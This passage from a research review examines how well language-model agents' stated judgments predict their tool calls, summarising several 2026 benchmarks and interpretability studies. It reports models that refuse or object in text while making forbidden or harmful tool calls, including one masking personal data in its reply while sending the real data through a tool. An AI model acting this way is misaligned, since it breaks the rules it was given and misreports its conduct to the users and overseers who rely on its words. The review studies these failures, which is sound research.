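Judgments still helped predict which scenarios a given model would act in. Within each model, the rate of choosing to act in a scenario correlated at 0.41 to 0.75 with calling the proposed tool there. Between models, the correlation was −0.49, which is not significant with ten models and nearly disappeared when Pochampally left out the two Gemini models. The judgments therefore did not usefully predict which models would call the proposed tools most.

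The two versions differed in more than the form of the output, since the agent version did not mention permission or show the proposed action. An agent may have asked for permission less often because it had thought of a safer action, such as moving the thumbnail to the trash. Rewording the text question without changing its meaning also changed one model's rate of choosing to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

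### Objecting in words and acting anyway

Comparing the text and tool calls from a single run removes most of these differences. In *Mind the GAP* (unrelated to Mahajan and colleagues' similarly titled study of values), Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) did this for six models with mock tools in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. They gave the models requests for data or actions that the rules prohibited, and counted a divergence when a model attempted a forbidden call but in its final message refused the request and revealed no personal data.

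Even when the instructions told models to check that an action was authorized, models refused in text while making a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. To judge how far to trust a refusal, someone needs to know the share of refusals that accompanied a forbidden call. Under these safety instructions, that share ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, it reached 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

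Not all of these cases are contradictions, because the final message comes after the calls. A model may look up a record, see that it is sensitive and decline to pass it on. In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira consider such cases hard to explain as exploration, but a model that looked up a record before deciding whether to share it would also make one call and then refuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes masked personal details in its text while putting the real ones in a tool call, which is a better example of text and tool calls diverging.

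How often a model calls tools also affects the results. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude called no tool in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24%.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 108 clearly unethical workplace requests in five languages. The models had tools that also have legitimate uses. Of 194,400 trials, 16,822 included a substantive call, meaning one that did more than query the database and had at least one meaningful input. A judge model read the final text and the calls from these trials, and in 8.57% of them it found a refusal or an ethical objection alongside a harmful call. In 86.19%, the tested model simply complied.

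| Model | Substantive calls (cases) | Share with an objection and a harmful call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 272 | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,603 | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,246 | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,036 | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 1.0% |
| Sabiá-4 | 79 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | undefined |

Llama 3.1 8B accounts for about 42% of the divergent cases. Six models made substantive calls but had no divergent cases: DeepSeek V3.2, two Gemma 4 models, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax M2.7 and Sabiá-4. Some of these zeros are weak evidence because they rest on few calls. GPT-5 mini made only three, and a model that objected in half of its harmful calls would still have a one-in-eight chance of showing no case in three calls. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they have no rate.

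The 8.57% is a share of runs with substantive calls and the 79.3% is a share of refusals, so the two are not directly comparable. If we assume that every trial without a substantive call in Bonás and colleagues' data was a refusal, we can roughly estimate that just under 1% of refusals or objections came with a harmful call overall, and about 11% did for Llama 3.1 8B. What a model wrote was therefore usually a good guide to whether it acted, but much less so for some models.

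The judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers labeled 83 Portuguese cases and found that a third of the judge's "objection plus harmful call" labels were wrong and that the judge had missed some real cases. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an overall rate of 12.9%, with an interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. An objection also isn't always a refusal, since a model can call a request illegal without saying that it won't carry it out.

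### Why recognizing a bad action may not prevent it

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found only a loose link between the answers and tool calls of three open-weight models. Each model saw each scenario twice, once to label a proposed call as allowed or blocked and once to choose the next call. In 60 of the scenarios, the proposed call would have worked but broken a stated rule.

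Qwen3-32B correctly labeled the forbidden tool call as blocked but still gave it a higher probability score than the alternatives in 16 of the 60 scenarios. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. The program did not carry out any calls.

Chen and colleagues then changed the models' internal activations in the direction that pushed the label toward "blocked". This affected the choice of call less than 11% as much as a change designed to alter that choice. Different internal factors seem to have controlled the label and the call, even though the same weights produced both.

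However, a written "blocked" verdict in the prompt strongly shifted the choice of tool call. This fits the priming described earlier, since a written answer can influence the next action even if the process that produced the answer has little direct control over actions.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusals appears once a tool is available, before the model uses it. A questionnaire meant to predict an agent's behavior should therefore probably include the agent's tool definitions in the prompt.

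### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

An agent can also act against its own beliefs about the situation. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this using 3,194 moves that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made in a small grid world. The agent saw the whole map at every step and had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal.

They estimated its beliefs with probes, small classifiers trained to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from the model's internal activations. The probes give a probability for each possible state. To estimate how much the model valued each state, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the values that best explain the moves an agent makes. The belief-action gap is then

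gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

where both expectations use the probes' probabilities. Suppose the probes put an 80% probability on cell X and 20% on cell Y. Moving right leads to a state worth 1 from X and 0 from Y, for an expected value of 0.8. Moving up leads to a state worth 0.5 from either cell. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.3.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The model's beliefs were no easier to read after reasoning. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the agent uses its information rather than from missing information.

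The size of the gap depends on the estimated values, which were not very accurate. On new states, they predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may come from errors in these estimates. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the two averages may not be on quite the same scale.

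A few examples from direct questions don't depend on these estimates. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. But asking about a wall draws attention to it, and the model may not have used that information when it moved.

In strategic games, the rules fix the payoffs, so researchers don't need to infer values. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model could earn by acting on its beliefs with the payoff it actually earns. It reports a gap even for beliefs the model has stated.

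### Calculating the right answer and choosing another

In an earlier experiment, a model wrote out the correct calculation and then often did not follow it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 27B play 64 games. In each game, it chose 50 times among buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to use upper confidence bound, a standard algorithm in which the player presses the button with the highest score. A button's score is higher if its past rewards have been high and if the player has rarely tried it.

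The model's calculation identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

The agent kept to familiar buttons even though the instructions determined which button was right and the model had worked it out, so this looks like a failure of execution. Someone who saw only the button presses might call it status quo bias, but an agent with that bias would value familiar buttons more and need a larger expected reward to try a new one. The two problems call for different remedies, since changing what an agent values won't help if it doesn't act on its values.

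The experiment can't fully rule out a preference strong enough to override the instructions. One check would be to tell the model to press a specific unfamiliar button. Pochampally ran a similar check by giving three models the correct decision, which they carried out with 99.4% to 100% accuracy. If Gemma 2 passed such a check, the problem would be in how it gets from its calculation to its choice, not in an inability or refusal to press new buttons.

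Gemma 2 is an old model, and reasoning may remove much of this failure. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognize that a task needs an external tool and then call it. The standard version of Qwen3-235B judged this correctly but acted wrongly 43 percentage points more often than it did the reverse. For the reasoning version, the difference was 2 points.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes another cause: models struggle to choose at random even when they know the right probabilities. An agent that is indifferent between a mug and a chocolate bar might accurately say so but still keep the mug every time.

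### A question that every model passes

A questionnaire can also fail to predict behavior because every model gives nearly the same answer. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. Each model then faced such a conflict, chose from a list of options and chose again after someone challenged its decision. A judge model rated the initial commitment from 1 to 5.

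| Model | Average commitment | Complied after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 94.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.98 | 97.1% |

Every run scored 4 or 5, so these averages imply that the judge gave a 5 in 90% to 98% of runs. Scores this close to the top of the scale leave little variation to predict anything with, which is known as a ceiling effect. Predicting compliance from a high score would have been right 94% to 97% of the time, but so would predicting compliance in every run regardless of score. The averages rank the three models in the right order, but that would happen by chance one time in six.

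Answers to the question also didn't reflect a change in one model's behavior. Gemma 4 complied in 91.2% of runs without a persona and memories of resisting pressure, and in 97.1% of runs with them. The judge rated its commitment as strong or absolute in all of these runs. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their question produced no useful variation and suggest that a more specific one might. They don't report whether runs that scored 4 were more likely to end in a violation. The models also made their later decisions by answering multiple-choice questions, not by sending tool calls. Because they answered in the same conversation, their earlier commitments may have made them more likely to comply.

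A question about the endowment effect could easily have the same flaw. Nearly every model would probably say it would accept a swap that benefits the customer. Answers could vary more if the question asked how much better the offer must be before the model would swap. Researchers could pilot the questions and drop any that all the models answer alike.

### Asking and acting in one exchange test

For biases, these results mean that a model's text answer can be a poor guide to its tool call, even when both come from the same context. Copying an agent's full history into a questionnaire would give the model the same information in both settings, but its answer might still not match the trade it makes.

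An exchange test could directly measure whether an agent's tool call matches what it says. When the offer appears, the agent would first write whether the customer should swap the mug for the chocolate, then send a call to keep or swap. Getting the text before the call would avoid the timing problem in Cartagena and Teixeira's benchmark. Episodes without the recommendation request would again control for priming.

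If the agent recommends the swap but keeps the mug, the researcher could restart from the same point and order it to swap, as in the earlier check for failed trades. If the agent then swaps, its written recommendation was a poor guide to what it would do on its own.
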